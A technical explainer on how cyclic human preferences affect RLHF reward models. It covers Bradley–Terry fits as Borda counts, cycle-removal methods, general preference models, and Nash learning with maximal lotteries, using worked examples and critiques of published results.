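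which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. As Pukdee and colleagues prove, training therefore minimizes the average of D over all pairs, with each pair weighted by its share of the comparisons.

At the minimum of the training loss, the updates that would raise a response's reward cancel those that would lower it, which means the response wins as many comparisons as the model predicts. Only these totals have to match, so the predictions for individual pairs can all be wrong.

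In the running example, the cycle with majorities of 2/3, the model's predicted probabilities are wrong for all three pairs. If the pairs are equally common, each response wins half of its comparisons. Equal rewards predict one half for every pair, which matches those totals, and because the loss is convex, no other reward differences fit as well. The resulting loss exceeds that of the true probabilities by D(2/3, 1/2), about 0.057 nats per comparison (a nat is about 1.44 bits). More labels or a larger network would not reduce this excess.

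### Splitting the log-odds into scores and cycles

When choices are close to even, the fit has a simpler description. Let ℓ be the raters' log-odds for a pair and m the reward difference that the model assigns. Near one half, a probability changes by about a quarter of the change in log-odds, and D(p, q) is about 2(p − q)². Together these give

D ≈ (ℓ − m)² / 8.

Training then amounts to weighted least squares, picking the rewards whose differences have the smallest average squared distance from the log-odds. Xing proves this for small log-odds, but the approximation is often good for larger ones. In the running example, the approximate loss is (ln 2)²/8, or about 0.060 nats, and the exact loss is 0.057. For the Chatbot Arena votes, where the largest log-odds were near 1.8, the approximate loss is 0.0038 bits and the exact loss is 0.0034.

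*Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) showed which parts of the data least squares keeps and which it discards. For three responses, the incidence matrix records which rewards enter each comparison and with what sign.

| Comparison | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| B over C | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| C over A | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying this matrix by the three rewards gives the differences r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A), which always sum to zero. Log-odds ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ for the same comparisons may have some other sum s, but we can split them into two parts:

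(ℓ₁, ℓ₂, ℓ₃) = (ℓ₁ − s/3, ℓ₂ − s/3, ℓ₃ − s/3) + (s/3, s/3, s/3).

The first part sums to zero around the loop, so some set of rewards produces it exactly. The second part has the same value at every step around the loop, and no rewards can produce any of it. The two parts are orthogonal, meaning their entry-by-entry products sum to zero. If the pairs are equally common, the first part is therefore the closest that reward differences can get to the log-odds, and the fit discards the second.

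The table applies this to three sets of log-odds, with the rewards shifted to average zero. The first is the earlier example of transitive data that Bradley–Terry can't fit, and the last comes from Xing.

| Log-odds: A over B, B over C, C over A | Part from scores | Cyclic part | Rewards of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, −1.5 | 0.83, 0.83, −1.67 | 0.17 each | 0.83, 0, −0.83 |
| 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 (running example) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.69 each | 0, 0, 0 |
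| ε, 5ε, −ε | −0.67ε, 3.33ε, −2.67ε | 1.67ε each | 0.67ε, 1.33ε, −2ε |

With more responses, the cyclic part splits into two pieces. Jiang and colleagues call one the curl, which consists of inconsistencies within triangles of compared responses. The other, the harmonic part, consists of inconsistencies that appear only around loops longer than a triangle. For example, if four responses A, B, C and D form a cycle and nobody has compared A with C or B with D, there are no triangles, so the cyclic part is entirely harmonic. If raters have compared every pair, the harmonic part is zero.

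Jiang and colleagues use the split to judge how far to trust a ranking. In their example, gourmets can't agree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. The inconsistencies occur within each group of three similar foods, so the ranking is reliable for comparing the two groups but not for ordering the foods within them. They also warn that a large cyclic part isn't necessarily noise.

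A small cyclic part doesn't show that the rewards measure quality, either. Xing points out that a consistent preference for some format adds a fixed bonus to each response that has it. Scalar scores can represent this bias exactly, and the reward model learns it too.

### The ranking depends on the sampling

Equal rewards are the best fit to the running example only when the three pairs are equally common. If raters never compare C with A, the model can fit the remaining comparisons perfectly by setting A's reward ln 2 above B's and B's ln 2 above C's. A's reward is then ln 4 above C's, so the model predicts that A beats C with probability 0.8, when the true probability is 1/3. A test on held-out comparisons wouldn't reveal the error if it also left out that pair.

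The next table shows the exact fit for intermediate cases, with B's reward set to zero.

| How often raters compare C with A, relative to each other pair | Rewards of A, B, C | Predicted probability that A beats C |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.69, 0, −0.69 | 0.80 |
| One tenth as often | 0.52, 0, −0.52 | 0.74 |
| Half as often | 0.17, 0, −0.17 | 0.58 |
| Equally often | 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 |
| Twice as often | −0.13, 0, 0.13 | 0.43 |

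A comes first if raters compare A with C slightly less often than the other pairs, and C comes first if they compare them slightly more often. Leaving out the comparison of A with B puts B first, and leaving out B with C puts C first. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, work through the same three groups of raters and make the same point about omitted pairs. A developer could therefore get any of the three as the "best" response from the same raters by choosing which pair to omit. Few developers would do this deliberately, but unequal pair counts and chance variation in the labels also break the tie, so a trained model will almost always rank one of the three first.

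### A wrong ranking without a majority cycle

The fit can also reverse a majority when the majorities are transitive, as in the earlier example of uneven attention. In Xing's general form of that example, the log-odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, where ε is small and positive (the earlier percentages correspond to ε = 0.4). Every majority agrees with the order A, B, C, but the least-squares rewards put B above A, at 10ε/3 and 8ε/3 respectively, with C's reward set to 0.

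This happens because each response's total wins must match the model's prediction. When all pairs are equally common, a response's least-squares reward (again shifted to average zero) is one third of the sum of its log-odds against the other two. A gets ε from each opponent, while B loses ε to A but gains 5ε from C. B's large win over C therefore outweighs its narrow loss to A, even though that win is not direct evidence of whether B is better than A.

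Sampling matters here too. If raters compare A with B w times as often as they compare each other pair, the least-squares gap between A and B is

r(A) − r(B) = ε(w − 2) / (w + 1/2).

For small ε, A therefore comes first only if raters see A and B together more than twice as often as each of the other pairs.

More labels at the same sampling rates would only make the wrong order more certain. A different method could report that most raters prefer A to B, but it couldn't recover the size of the true differences. Xing proves that if attention can vary freely between pairs, any rewards in the order A, B, C could have produced these data. If raters may also lean towards one response of a pair for reasons unrelated to quality, any rewards at all could have produced them.

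### Reward learning as a Borda count

B's success in Xing's example is familiar from voting theory. In the Borda count, a candidate gets one point for each rival ranked below it on each ballot, and the candidate with the most points wins. With raters in place of ballots, a response's Borda score is the sum of its win probabilities against all the others. At ε = 0.4, B scores 0.40 + 0.88 = 1.28, which is higher than A's 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20.

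Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in 2024 that the fitted rewards rank responses in exactly this order. The proof follows from the matching of wins. Suppose developers draw the two responses in each pair independently, and let m(X) be the chance that a draw is X. If a response's comparison with itself counts as half a win, the best fit satisfies

Σ m(X) p(A, X) = Σ m(X) σ(r(A) − r(X)),

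where both sums run over all responses X. The left side is A's average win rate against a random draw. The right side increases with r(A), and it is the same function for every response. A response with a higher average win rate must therefore have a higher reward. If every response is equally likely to be drawn, this is the Borda order. Otherwise it is a Borda count in which wins against common responses count for more.

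This explains the ties in the running example, where every response has a Borda score of 1. It also means reward learning inherits the Borda count's known faults. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people. Two of them rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Blue is the first choice of a majority, but the Borda scores are 7 for red, 6 for blue and 2 for green. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these preferences gives red a reward 0.31 higher than blue's, which predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, although only 40% do.

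One could defend this result on the grounds that red is nobody's last choice, while two of the five people rank blue last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this preference for broadly acceptable options may be one reason trained models can feel like a "safe average".

The effect of irrelevant options is harder to defend. If nobody had asked about green, blue would have beaten red by three votes to two. If the comparisons had also included a second shade of blue that everyone ranked just below the first, the original blue would have scored 11 and red 9. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists this sensitivity to near-duplicates among the Borda count's failures. In a reward model, the order of two responses can therefore depend on what else the language model wrote.

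### When each pair has only one label

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that reward learning gives the highest reward to a response that beats every other by majority, and that if the majority preferences form a ranking, the rewards reproduce it.

The difference comes from their assumption that raters compare every pair of responses to a prompt and give each pair exactly one label. A response's win rate against any other is then 0 or 1, so its Borda score is the number of opponents it beats, and a response that beats all the others gets the highest score. If the labels form a ranking of n responses, the scores run from n − 1 down to 0 in the same order. Voting theorists call ranking by number of majority wins the Copeland rule, and under this assumption it gives the same ranking as the Borda count. If there are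 only three responses and their labels form a cycle, all three still get equal rewards.

This theorem's "majority" is one rater's verdict, which may not be what most raters think. Suppose developers ask one randomly chosen person from the group of five about each pair of colours.

| Result of the three labels | Probability |
|---|---|
| Red beats both others | 40% |
| Blue beats both others | 36% |
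| Cycle, with equal rewards | 24% |

The rewards agree with the labels whenever the labels have a winner, as the theorem implies, but the winner is more often red than blue. A network that learns from many similar prompts also tends to average their labels, which reintroduces the win rates between 0 and 1 that the assumption excludes.

The theorem determines the order of the rewards but not their size. If a response wins every comparison, raising its reward always lowers the loss, so no finite reward is best. The gap between its reward and the others then depends on when the developers stop training and on anything else that limits the size of the rewards.

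Xiao and colleagues offer the theorem as an explanation for why RLHF works well in practice, but it fits some datasets better than others. The contractors in Ouyang and colleagues' project ranked all the responses to a prompt, so each contractor's pairs form a complete set with one label per pair. For such a set, the theorem guarantees only that the rewards reproduce that contractor's ranking. A dataset with a single pair per prompt has no larger ranking to reproduce.

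Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental", because developers collect one label per pair to save money. They propose that developers who collect several labels per pair replace them with one label for the majority choice. The fitted rewards then follow the Copeland rule, and blue comes first among the colours, with two majority wins to red's one. This takes many more labels and doesn't help with a majority cycle. In the running example, each response has one majority win, so the rewards are still equal.

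### Richer representations and hidden cycles

The Borda result assumes that the model can give every response its own reward. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) calls such reward functions unrestricted. Real reward models use a pretrained language model to turn a prompt and response into a list of numbers, called a representation, and convert that list into a reward, so two responses with the same representation get the same reward.

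Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, ask how this affects the loss. For each pair, let p̃ be the average of the raters' probabilities over all the pairs that the representation can't tell apart from it. The avoidable part of the loss then splits exactly:

average D(p, q) = average D(p, p̃) + average D(p̃, q).

The first term, the embedding loss, comes from treating different responses as the same. The second, the agreement cost, arises when no scores fit even the averaged probabilities, or when training hasn't found the best scores.

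Dong and colleagues illustrate this with the running example. They give each response two binary features: (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (1, 1) for C. A representation that keeps only the first feature merges A with C. B loses to A two-thirds of the time and beats C two-thirds of the time, so its average win rate against the merged pair is one half. Equal rewards fit this perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero, while the embedding loss is 0.057 nats per comparison. A representation with both features separates all three responses and exposes the cycle. The embedding loss falls to zero, but the agreement cost rises to 0.057 nats, leaving the total loss unchanged.

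Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the avoidable loss for any representation, provided that the rewards don't make more extreme predictions than p̃ does:

avoidable loss ≥ 2e + (λ² / 2)P, where λ = ln((1 + 2δ) / (1 − 2δ)).

Here e is the average squared difference between p and p̃. P is the chance that three random responses form a cycle in which every majority is at least 1/2 + δ, with less weight on cycles that have lopsided majorities. In the running example with both features, δ can be 1/6, and the bound is 0.012 nats. The true loss is 0.038 nats rather than 0.057 because this calculation includes draws that pair a response with itself.

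As a representation gains detail, e can only fall. Dong and colleagues also prove that a lower bound on P can only rise as detail is added. They conclude that very coarse and very detailed representations can both be worse than one with an intermediate level of detail.

They tested this on synthetic data and on three real datasets: joke ratings, sushi rankings, and human votes on MT-Bench responses. For the real data, they took representations from two pretrained text encoders and varied the number of dimensions. With more dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, as predicted. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. They found the same pattern for direct preference optimization.

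Cycles alone can't explain why the total rose again at high dimensions. A richer representation that keeps every distinction a coarser one makes can produce every reward function the coarser one can, so the best achievable loss can't increase. The rise must also reflect how the experiments fitted the rewards or estimated the loss. The split is still useful for diagnosis, because a developer whose loss is mostly agreement cost has little to gain from a larger encoder.

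### What the trained language model does

Reinforcement learning multiplies each response's old probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. If the running example's rewards are equal, the language model keeps writing A, B and C as often as before. That may be a reasonable outcome, but the rewards would also be equal if raters had found the three responses equally good.

Unequal sampling affects the language model much more than the rewards. Suppose the old model wrote the three responses equally often and β = 0.1. If raters compared C with A half as often as the other pairs, A's reward is only 0.17 above B's, but the trained model writes A 82% of the time. If raters never compared C with A, the trained model writes A 99.9% of the time, even though two in three raters prefer C to A. In Xing's example with ε = 0.4, the trained model writes B about 3.4 times as often as A, although the majority prefers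 A.

Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the language model always writes the response with the highest reward. Kim and colleagues describe the whole procedure as a rule that always picks the Borda winner. Liu and colleagues prove that the Borda winner need not be the Condorcet winner, even when one exists.

A larger penalty preserves more variety. If β = 1 and the old model gave A and B equal probability, the trained model writes them in the ratio e^(r(A) − r(B)), which under Bradley–Terry equals the odds that raters pick A over B. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the model writes A 60% of the time and B 40%. Xiao and colleagues call this preference matching and prove that it is possible for every pair at once only when Bradley–Terry fits, so it is impossible in the running example.

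Some developers repeat the process, collecting new comparisons between the latest model's responses and training again. With cyclic preferences, this can make the language model favour each response in turn. Suppose it currently writes B 60% of the time and A and C 20% each, and the developers draw both responses in each pair from it. A has the highest average win rate because it beats the most common response, and its fitted reward is 0.27 above B's, which is 0.27 above C's. With β = 0.1, the trained model writes A 83% of the time. In the next round, C gets the highest reward because it beats A, and once C is common, B will get the highest reward.

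Dong and colleagues prove that repeated training of this kind can settle only where all the responses the model still writes have the same reward. In the running example, that means the model writes all three responses equally often or writes only one of them. The equal mixture is unstable because each round of training enlarges any small departure from it.

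## Should cycles be removed, or can training do without a single score?

A developer can stop training from going around a cycle by treating the cycle as an error, removing enough comparisons to break it, and fitting a scalar reward to the rest. Alternatively, the developer can treat the cycle as information. This requires a model that can predict all three majorities at once and a new goal for the language model, because there is no highest reward to aim for.

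Removing cycles makes most sense when raters judge a single quality. If three explanations have a true order of accuracy, any cycle in the judgments contains at least one mistake, and a reward model shouldn't learn from that mistake. Removal is harder to defend in the running example, because Ann, Ben and Cem make no mistakes, and deleting any of the three majorities discards a preference that two of them share.

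### The smallest set of comparisons to delete

To remove every cycle while keeping as much data as possible, the developer can delete the smallest set of comparisons whose removal leaves no cycle, which computer scientists call a minimum feedback arc set. Some ranking then agrees with every remaining comparison. Each deleted comparison must contradict that ranking, since otherwise the developer could have kept it, so reversing the deleted comparisons instead would make the whole dataset fit the ranking. The problem is therefore the same as finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons, which voting theorists call the Kemeny ranking.

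If the comparisons come with vote shares, the developer can look for the set of comparisons with the smallest total margin whose deletion removes every cycle. Suppose raters pick A over B 60% of the time, B over C 70% and C over A 80%. A over B has the smallest margin, and deleting it leaves the ranking B, C, A. When each comparison in a cycle of three has only one label, the margins are equal and the choice of which to delete is arbitrary.

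Finding the smallest set of comparisons to remove so that no cycles remain is NP-hard. No known method is fast on every large case, and any such method would also lead to fast solutions for many other hard problems. The difficulty matters less for a handful of responses to one prompt. Eight responses have 40,320 possible rankings, which a computer can check almost instantly, but twenty have about 2.4 × 10^18.

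### Removing cycles during training

*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; first titled *Taming the Judge*) removes cycles during reinforcement learning. The language model writes several responses to a prompt, and an AI judge compares every pair. A quick approximate method then ranks the responses. It repeatedly puts any response that no remaining response beats in the highest open place, and any response that beats no remaining response in the lowest. If there are none of either kind, it puts the response with the largest surplus of wins over losses in the highest open place. It then deletes the comparisons that contradict the ranking. Each response's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses, rescaled within the group.

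In a lone cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, every surplus is zero, so the program's tie-breaking rule determines which response comes first. If that is A, the program deletes C ≻ A and gives A, B and C rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The language model then learns to write A more often, although the judgments as a whole don't favour A. Plain win rates would have given all three responses the same reward. In larger groups, the other comparisons can make it less arbitrary which response comes first.

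The next table gives scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, for a 14-billion-parameter model. The scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of about 1, and each trained model's average is over five runs.

| How the judge's comparisons become rewards | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| No training | 49.1 |
| Plain win rates | 51.6 |
| Break cycles at random | 51.6 |
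| Reverse the conflicting comparisons | 51.0 |
| Least-squares scores | 52.5 |
| Delete the comparisons that contradict the ranking | 52.9 |

Most of the improvement comes from training on the judge's preferences at all. Deleting comparisons scores 1.3 points higher than using plain win rates, and a t-test on these averages gives p of about 0.09. Least-squares scores come within 0.4 points of that result without deleting anything. In any group without ties, least-squares scores should match plain win rates exactly after rescaling, because both depend only on how many comparisons a response wins. The 0.9-point gap between these two methods must therefore come from groups with ties or from chance, and either could also explain much of the 1.3 points.

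The method can help only on prompts where the judge's verdicts form a cycle, because it deletes nothing from the others. With four responses per prompt, Liu, Zhang and colleagues found cycles on 5–9% of prompts, depending on the judge (5.0% for GPT-5.2). Deciding each verdict by coin flip would produce cycles on 62.5% of prompts.

### Cleaning a judge's training data

In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) cleaned the data used to train a small model as a judge. A larger model, Qwen2.5-Max, had produced the data by comparing 14 language models' responses to AlpacaEval prompts, judging each pair in both orders. If its verdict changed with the order, the researchers counted the pair as a tie. They then looked for groups in which a chain of wins or ties led from every response to every other. Within each group, they ranked the responses by number of wins, counting a tie as a win for both,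 and kept only the judgments that agreed with the ranking. This left about 80% of the data.

A 7-billion-parameter model was trained on each version and tested on responses from seven other language models. The table shows averages over five training sets.

| Measure | All judgments | Cleaned judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Responses in an intransitive group | 64.28% | 50.50% |
| Structural entropy (higher means more tangled preferences) | 0.8113 | 0.7234 |
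| Agreement with the majority of human raters | 66.5% | 67.1% |
| Correlation with the human ranking of models | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Deleting a random fifth of the data had no such effect. On test prompts from the same source as the training data, about 60% of responses were in an intransitive group whether the model was trained on the full data or the random subset, compared with 47% after cleaning. The model trained on cleaned data was also more consistent than its teacher, which had 67.96% of its responses in such groups.

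These percentages are much higher than the rates of cycles in other studies because ties also create intransitive groups. For example, the earlier judge with a 1.5-point bonus for the first response ties A with B and B with C, but prefers C to A. This group would count as intransitive even though the judge has a fixed score for each response.

The cleaning may also work mainly by removing order effects. If a verdict changes with the order in which the responses are shown, it produces two contradictory training examples, and the filter always deletes at least one. A small model trained on the remaining data may learn to depend less on the order. The researchers could test this by deleting only the order reversals and measuring how much of the improvement remains.

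Curation can also remove cycles without anyone looking for them. For Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model from 2025, people and AI systems together curated a pool of 40 million preference pairs. If such curation keeps only labels that agree with an existing scalar reward model, it removes every cycle, but also every correct label that the existing model gets wrong. Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 50.0 on Arena-Hard with Skywork-Reward-V2 as the reward and 52.5 with their own method. But plain win rates from their judge already gave 51.9, so little of that lead comes from removing cycles.

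### Were the deleted judgments mistakes?

The main evidence that the deleted comparisons were errors comes from a simulation. Liu, Zhang and colleagues gave 8 to 12 imaginary responses a true ranking and made each judgment wrong with a fixed probability of 10% to 30%. On average, 85% of the comparisons their method deleted were errors, compared with 20% of all comparisons. Errors were deleted more often because a wrong judgment between two responses far apart in the ranking can form a cycle with each response ranked between them. It does so whenever the two judgments linking that response to the pair are both correct, which happens 49% to 81% of the time at these error rates. A correct judgment joins a cycle only if another judgment is wrong.

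The simulation assumes a true ranking, so it can show that the method finds errors if cycles come from errors, but not whether they do. In the running example, the method would delete a majority preference that the raters had reported correctly. Both papers acknowledge this possibility. Liu, Zhang and colleagues write that their method may filter out valid preferences when responses excel on different qualities, and Yu and colleagues describe a judge that prefers whichever response wins on two of three criteria.

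Agreement with humans would be more direct evidence, but cleaning raised it by only 0.6 percentage points. A low rate of cycles also doesn't show that a judge is accurate, because a judge that declares more ties makes fewer judgments that could form a cycle. Liu, Zhang and colleagues gave one judge four sets of instructions. The most accurate version chose the better response 85.7% of the time and had cycles on 6.7% of prompts, while the least accurate, at 76.8%, had cycles on only 2.3%.

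A developer could learn more by asking the judge to repeat the deleted comparisons, in both orders, and having people check a sample. Random errors should mostly disappear on the second attempt. A cycle that returns has some stable cause, as many AI judges' violations do. The cause might be a bias or a real conflict between criteria, and only human checks can tell which.

### Models that can represent a cycle

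A general preference model predicts the probability that A beats B without assuming that each response has its own score. The most direct kind is a pairwise network, which reads the prompt and both responses together. It can represent any cycle, but it needs a separate calculation for every pair. Comparing 100 responses takes 4,950 calculations, or 9,900 if each pair is run in both orders, whereas a scalar reward model needs 100. The network's predictions also depend on which response comes first, and shuffling the training data reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

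Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems. Their network reads each response once and gives it a short list of numbers, called an embedding. With two numbers per response, (a₁, a₂) for A and (b₁, b₂) for B, the predicted log-odds that A beats B are

s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

Swapping the responses changes the sign, so the probabilities of the two outcomes add to one. If every response's second number is 1, the formula becomes a₁ − b₁, which is Bradley–Terry.

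If we draw the embeddings as arrows of length 1 from the origin, s(A, B) is the sine of the anticlockwise angle from A's arrow to B's. If A, B and C are at 0°, 120° and 240°, each is 120° from the next, so s(A, B), s(B, C) and s(C, A) all equal sin 120°, about 0.87, and the model predicts a cycle. Multiplying the scores by 0.8 makes each log-odds about ln 2, which reproduces the running example's probabilities of 2/3.

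Each response needs at least two numbers in its embedding to represent a cycle of three. With only one, the score would be a fixed constant times a₁b₁. The score must change sign when A and B are swapped, but this product stays the same, so the score would have to be zero. Two numbers per response can fit any log-odds for three responses if the arrows can have different lengths, and Zhang and colleagues prove that 2n numbers per response are enough for any n responses. In practice, they fix the length at 1 and let the scale depend on the prompt. Two numbers then can't exactly fit a cycle in which one log-odds exceeds the other two combined, as in the 60–70–80 example (0.41, 0.85 and 1.39).

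Now suppose a fourth response, D, beats all three members of a cycle. In two dimensions, every response that D beats must lie less than half a turn anticlockwise from D's arrow. The arrows of a cycle surround the origin, so they can't all fit. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves that this pattern needs at least four numbers per response, and proposes a hybrid model that manages with three:

s(A, B) = r(A) − r(B) + (a₁b₂ − a₂b₁).

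A high enough r(D) puts D above the others, while the second part represents the cycle.

The paper also claims that, however many numbers the embedding has, some cycle can't be represented together with a response that beats all its members. Its proof chooses the cycle's vectors in advance so that they use every dimension. But with four numbers per response, the same cycle can be represented using two, leaving the other two for D, so the example doesn't establish the claim.

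The hybrid model also doesn't fully separate the ranking from the cycles. Its second part is purely cyclic only if the embeddings average zero. In one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), so this part also ranked responses.

### A game between responses

In 2023, Munos, Valko and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which uses a model's predicted pairwise probabilities to train a language model through a game. Two players each submit a response to the prompt, and the response the preference model favours wins. Players may choose their responses at random, with any probabilities. The language model learns to play an equilibrium, in which neither player can win more often by changing strategy. Because the rules are the same for both players, John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that some mixture of responses wins at least half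 the time against any opponent, whether or not the preferences contain cycles.

In the 60–70–80 example, let a, b and c be the probabilities of playing A, B and C. At the equilibrium, each response wins exactly half the time against the mixture, so its leads and deficits (relative to 50%) must cancel:

- For A: 0.1b − 0.3c = 0, so b = 3c.
- For B: −0.1a + 0.2c = 0, so a = 2c.

The probabilities sum to one, so 6c = 1, and the equilibrium probabilities of A, B and C are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. As a check, C wins 0.8 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1/6 = 0.5 of the time against this mixture.

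Other methods lead to different conclusions from the same votes. The table is for the case where raters see every pair equally often and the original language model was equally likely to write each of the three responses.

| Method | Result for the 60–70–80 cycle |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry rewards | B and C tie for first, 0.41 above A |
| Delete the narrowest majority | B first, C second, A last |
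| Equilibrium with win probabilities | A 33%, B 50%, C 17% |
| Equilibrium with log-odds | A 32%, B 53%, C 15% |
| Markov chain | A 27%, B 39%, C 34% |

A comes last under the first two methods, but the equilibrium gives it twice the probability of C because A is the only response that beats B. The fourth row uses the goal of Zhang and colleagues' training method, which is to maximize average log-odds instead of win probability.

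If one response beats every other by majority (a Condorcet winner), the equilibrium is to always play it. Suppose D beats each of A, B and C 51% of the time. A mixture that sometimes plays A, B or C wins less than half the time against D, so it can't be an equilibrium, even though A, B and C form a cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that, as the penalty for moving away from the original model shrinks to zero, the language model gives varied answers exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. Nash learning therefore doesn't protect minority preferences in general, since a response that 51% of people prefer to each alternative becomes the only one the model gives.

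### Maximal lotteries

Voting theorists had studied the same equilibrium long before. Germain Kreweras described it in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984. They treated the equilibrium probabilities as a lottery over candidates, now called a maximal lottery. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* proves that choosing this lottery is the only voting rule that satisfies two conditions. The first is that if two groups of voters would each choose the same lottery, the combined group must choose it too. The second is that adding near-duplicates of a candidate must not affect the other candidates' chances.

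The second condition addresses a fault of fitted rewards. In the example of five people and three colours, the fitted rewards ranked red above blue, and adding a second shade of blue reversed the order. The maximal lottery picks the original blue in both cases, because that shade beats each of the other colours in a majority vote.

Fishburn also developed a theory of individual choice without transitivity, which he called skew-symmetric bilinear utility. It replaces the utility u(A) of each option with a function φ(A, B) of each pair, where φ(B, A) = −φ(A, B). A person prefers one lottery to another if the average of φ over independent draws from the two is positive. The score s(A, B) of Zhang and colleagues has the same form. Someone whose preferences cycle among three options has no best option, but there is still a lottery over the three that they like at least as much as any other.

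### Training towards the equilibrium

Self-play can move a language model toward the equilibrium. In each round, the current model writes several responses to a prompt, and the preference model estimates how often each would beat the current model's responses. Training then multiplies each response's probability by e raised to a constant times its win rate, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a version that uses log-odds in place of win rates, the average of all the models produced over T rounds is within roughly 1/√T of the equilibrium. The latest model has no such guarantee and can keep cycling through A, C and B.

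A penalty on distance from the original model helps with this. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* studies a version in which the penalty applies to both players, and proves that the latest model converges exponentially fast with a suitable step size. If the log-odds are differences between two rewards, the opponent's choice doesn't affect which response is best for the player, and the solution is the same as in ordinary RLHF. If the cyclic part is small, the solution stays close to that of RLHF, and two rounds capture most of the difference.

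### Do the gains come from cycles?

General preference models predict cycles well when the data contain them. Zhang and colleagues built artificial cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Any ranking can match at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, or 67%. The first row of the next table gives the results on these cycles. The other rows compare the two kinds of model on ordinary benchmarks, using the best embedding size.

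| Test | Scalar reward | General preference model |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial cycles | 50.0–62.9% | 100% |
| RewardBench, 2-billion-parameter model | 74.85 | 82.29 |
| RewardBench, 8-billion-parameter model | 90.56 | 91.90 |
| RewardBench 2, 2-billion-parameter model (hybrid) | 55.93 | 57.63 |
| RewardBench 2, 8-billion-parameter model (hybrid) | 70.10 | 70.95 |

The test labels in the two benchmarks contain no cycles, so cycles there can't explain the gains. A RewardBench question has one better and one worse response, and most RewardBench 2 questions have one good response and three bad ones. A scalar reward of 1 for the preferred responses and 0 for the others would get every question right.

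Changes in the new models, such as the extra parameters and the prompt-dependent scale, are a more likely cause. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, removing the prompt-dependent scale lowered the smaller hybrid model's score by 1.14 points but raised the score of one version of the larger model by 0.37. Letting the embeddings vary in length raised that version's score by 0.58. These effects are about as large as the hybrid model's advantage. In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues' model, which lacks the separate score, did about as well as the scalar reward. The paper also cites the hybrid model's results on the "Ties" questions as evidence that the model handles complex preferences better, but its lead over the scalar reward is two of the 102 questions for the smaller model and one for the larger.

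The results are similar for language models trained on these predictions. Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of preference model in 12 settings, covering two model sizes, two training methods and three rounds. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, an AI judge compared the trained models' responses with GPT-4-Turbo's. The general preference model led to higher win rates and longer responses in all 12 settings. Because AI judges tend to favour longer responses, AlpacaEval also reports a win rate corrected for length. On that measure, the general preference model did worse in 10 of the 12 settings. In the most extreme case, the average response grew from 1,969 to 3,249 tokens, and the corrected win rate fell from 40.4% to 39.0%.

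After the same correction, the hybrid model in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* reached 52.2% on AlpacaEval with a 9-billion-parameter language model, compared with 48.8% for a scalar reward. But the method also changes the weights of the model's two parts between rounds. In round t, it multiplies the score difference by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. The cyclic part therefore has no weight in the first round, 29% of its fitted weight in the second and 42% in the third, while the score difference always has more than its fitted weight. Some of the improvement may come from the extra weight on the score difference. Running the same schedule without the cyclic part could test this.

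### Objections to playing the equilibrium

The easiest objection to training without a single score to answer is that it takes too much compute. Comparing every pair of responses with a pairwise network does take a lot, but an embedding model processes each response only once. Removing cycles also takes a lot of compute if an AI judge has to compare every pair first.

Estimation error is more serious. If A beats B 51% of the time instead of 60%, the equilibrium plays A 39% of the time, B 59% and C 2%. If A beats B only 49% of the time, B beats both rivals and the equilibrium plays only B. A developer would need about 10,000 votes on that pair to tell the two cases apart with reasonable confidence. Unlike a scalar model, which can't represent cycles, a general preference model can also mistake noise for a cycle.

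Scalar rewards have the same weakness without a penalty. In the 60–70–80 example, B and C have equal rewards, so the slightest error determines which one the language model always writes. A penalty makes both methods more stable. With β = 0.1 and an original model that wrote the three responses equally often, moving A's share against B from 51% to 49% changes the equilibrium's probabilities by only one or two percentage points.

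Winning more votes can also make a response less likely to be played at equilibrium. If A's share against B rises from 60% to 65%, the probability of playing A falls from 33% to 31%. B becomes a worse choice, which makes C safer to play, and C beats A. This is sound strategy against an opponent who exploits every weakness, but a person asking a question isn't an opponent. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* argues that Nash learning is too pessimistic for this reason. It proposes starting from one response and repeatedly drawing a new one, with probability proportional to the original model's probability times the odds that raters prefer the new response to the current one. The long-run frequencies, shown in the last row of the earlier table, stay closer to the original model, partly because this method has no setting that weakens the original model's influence.

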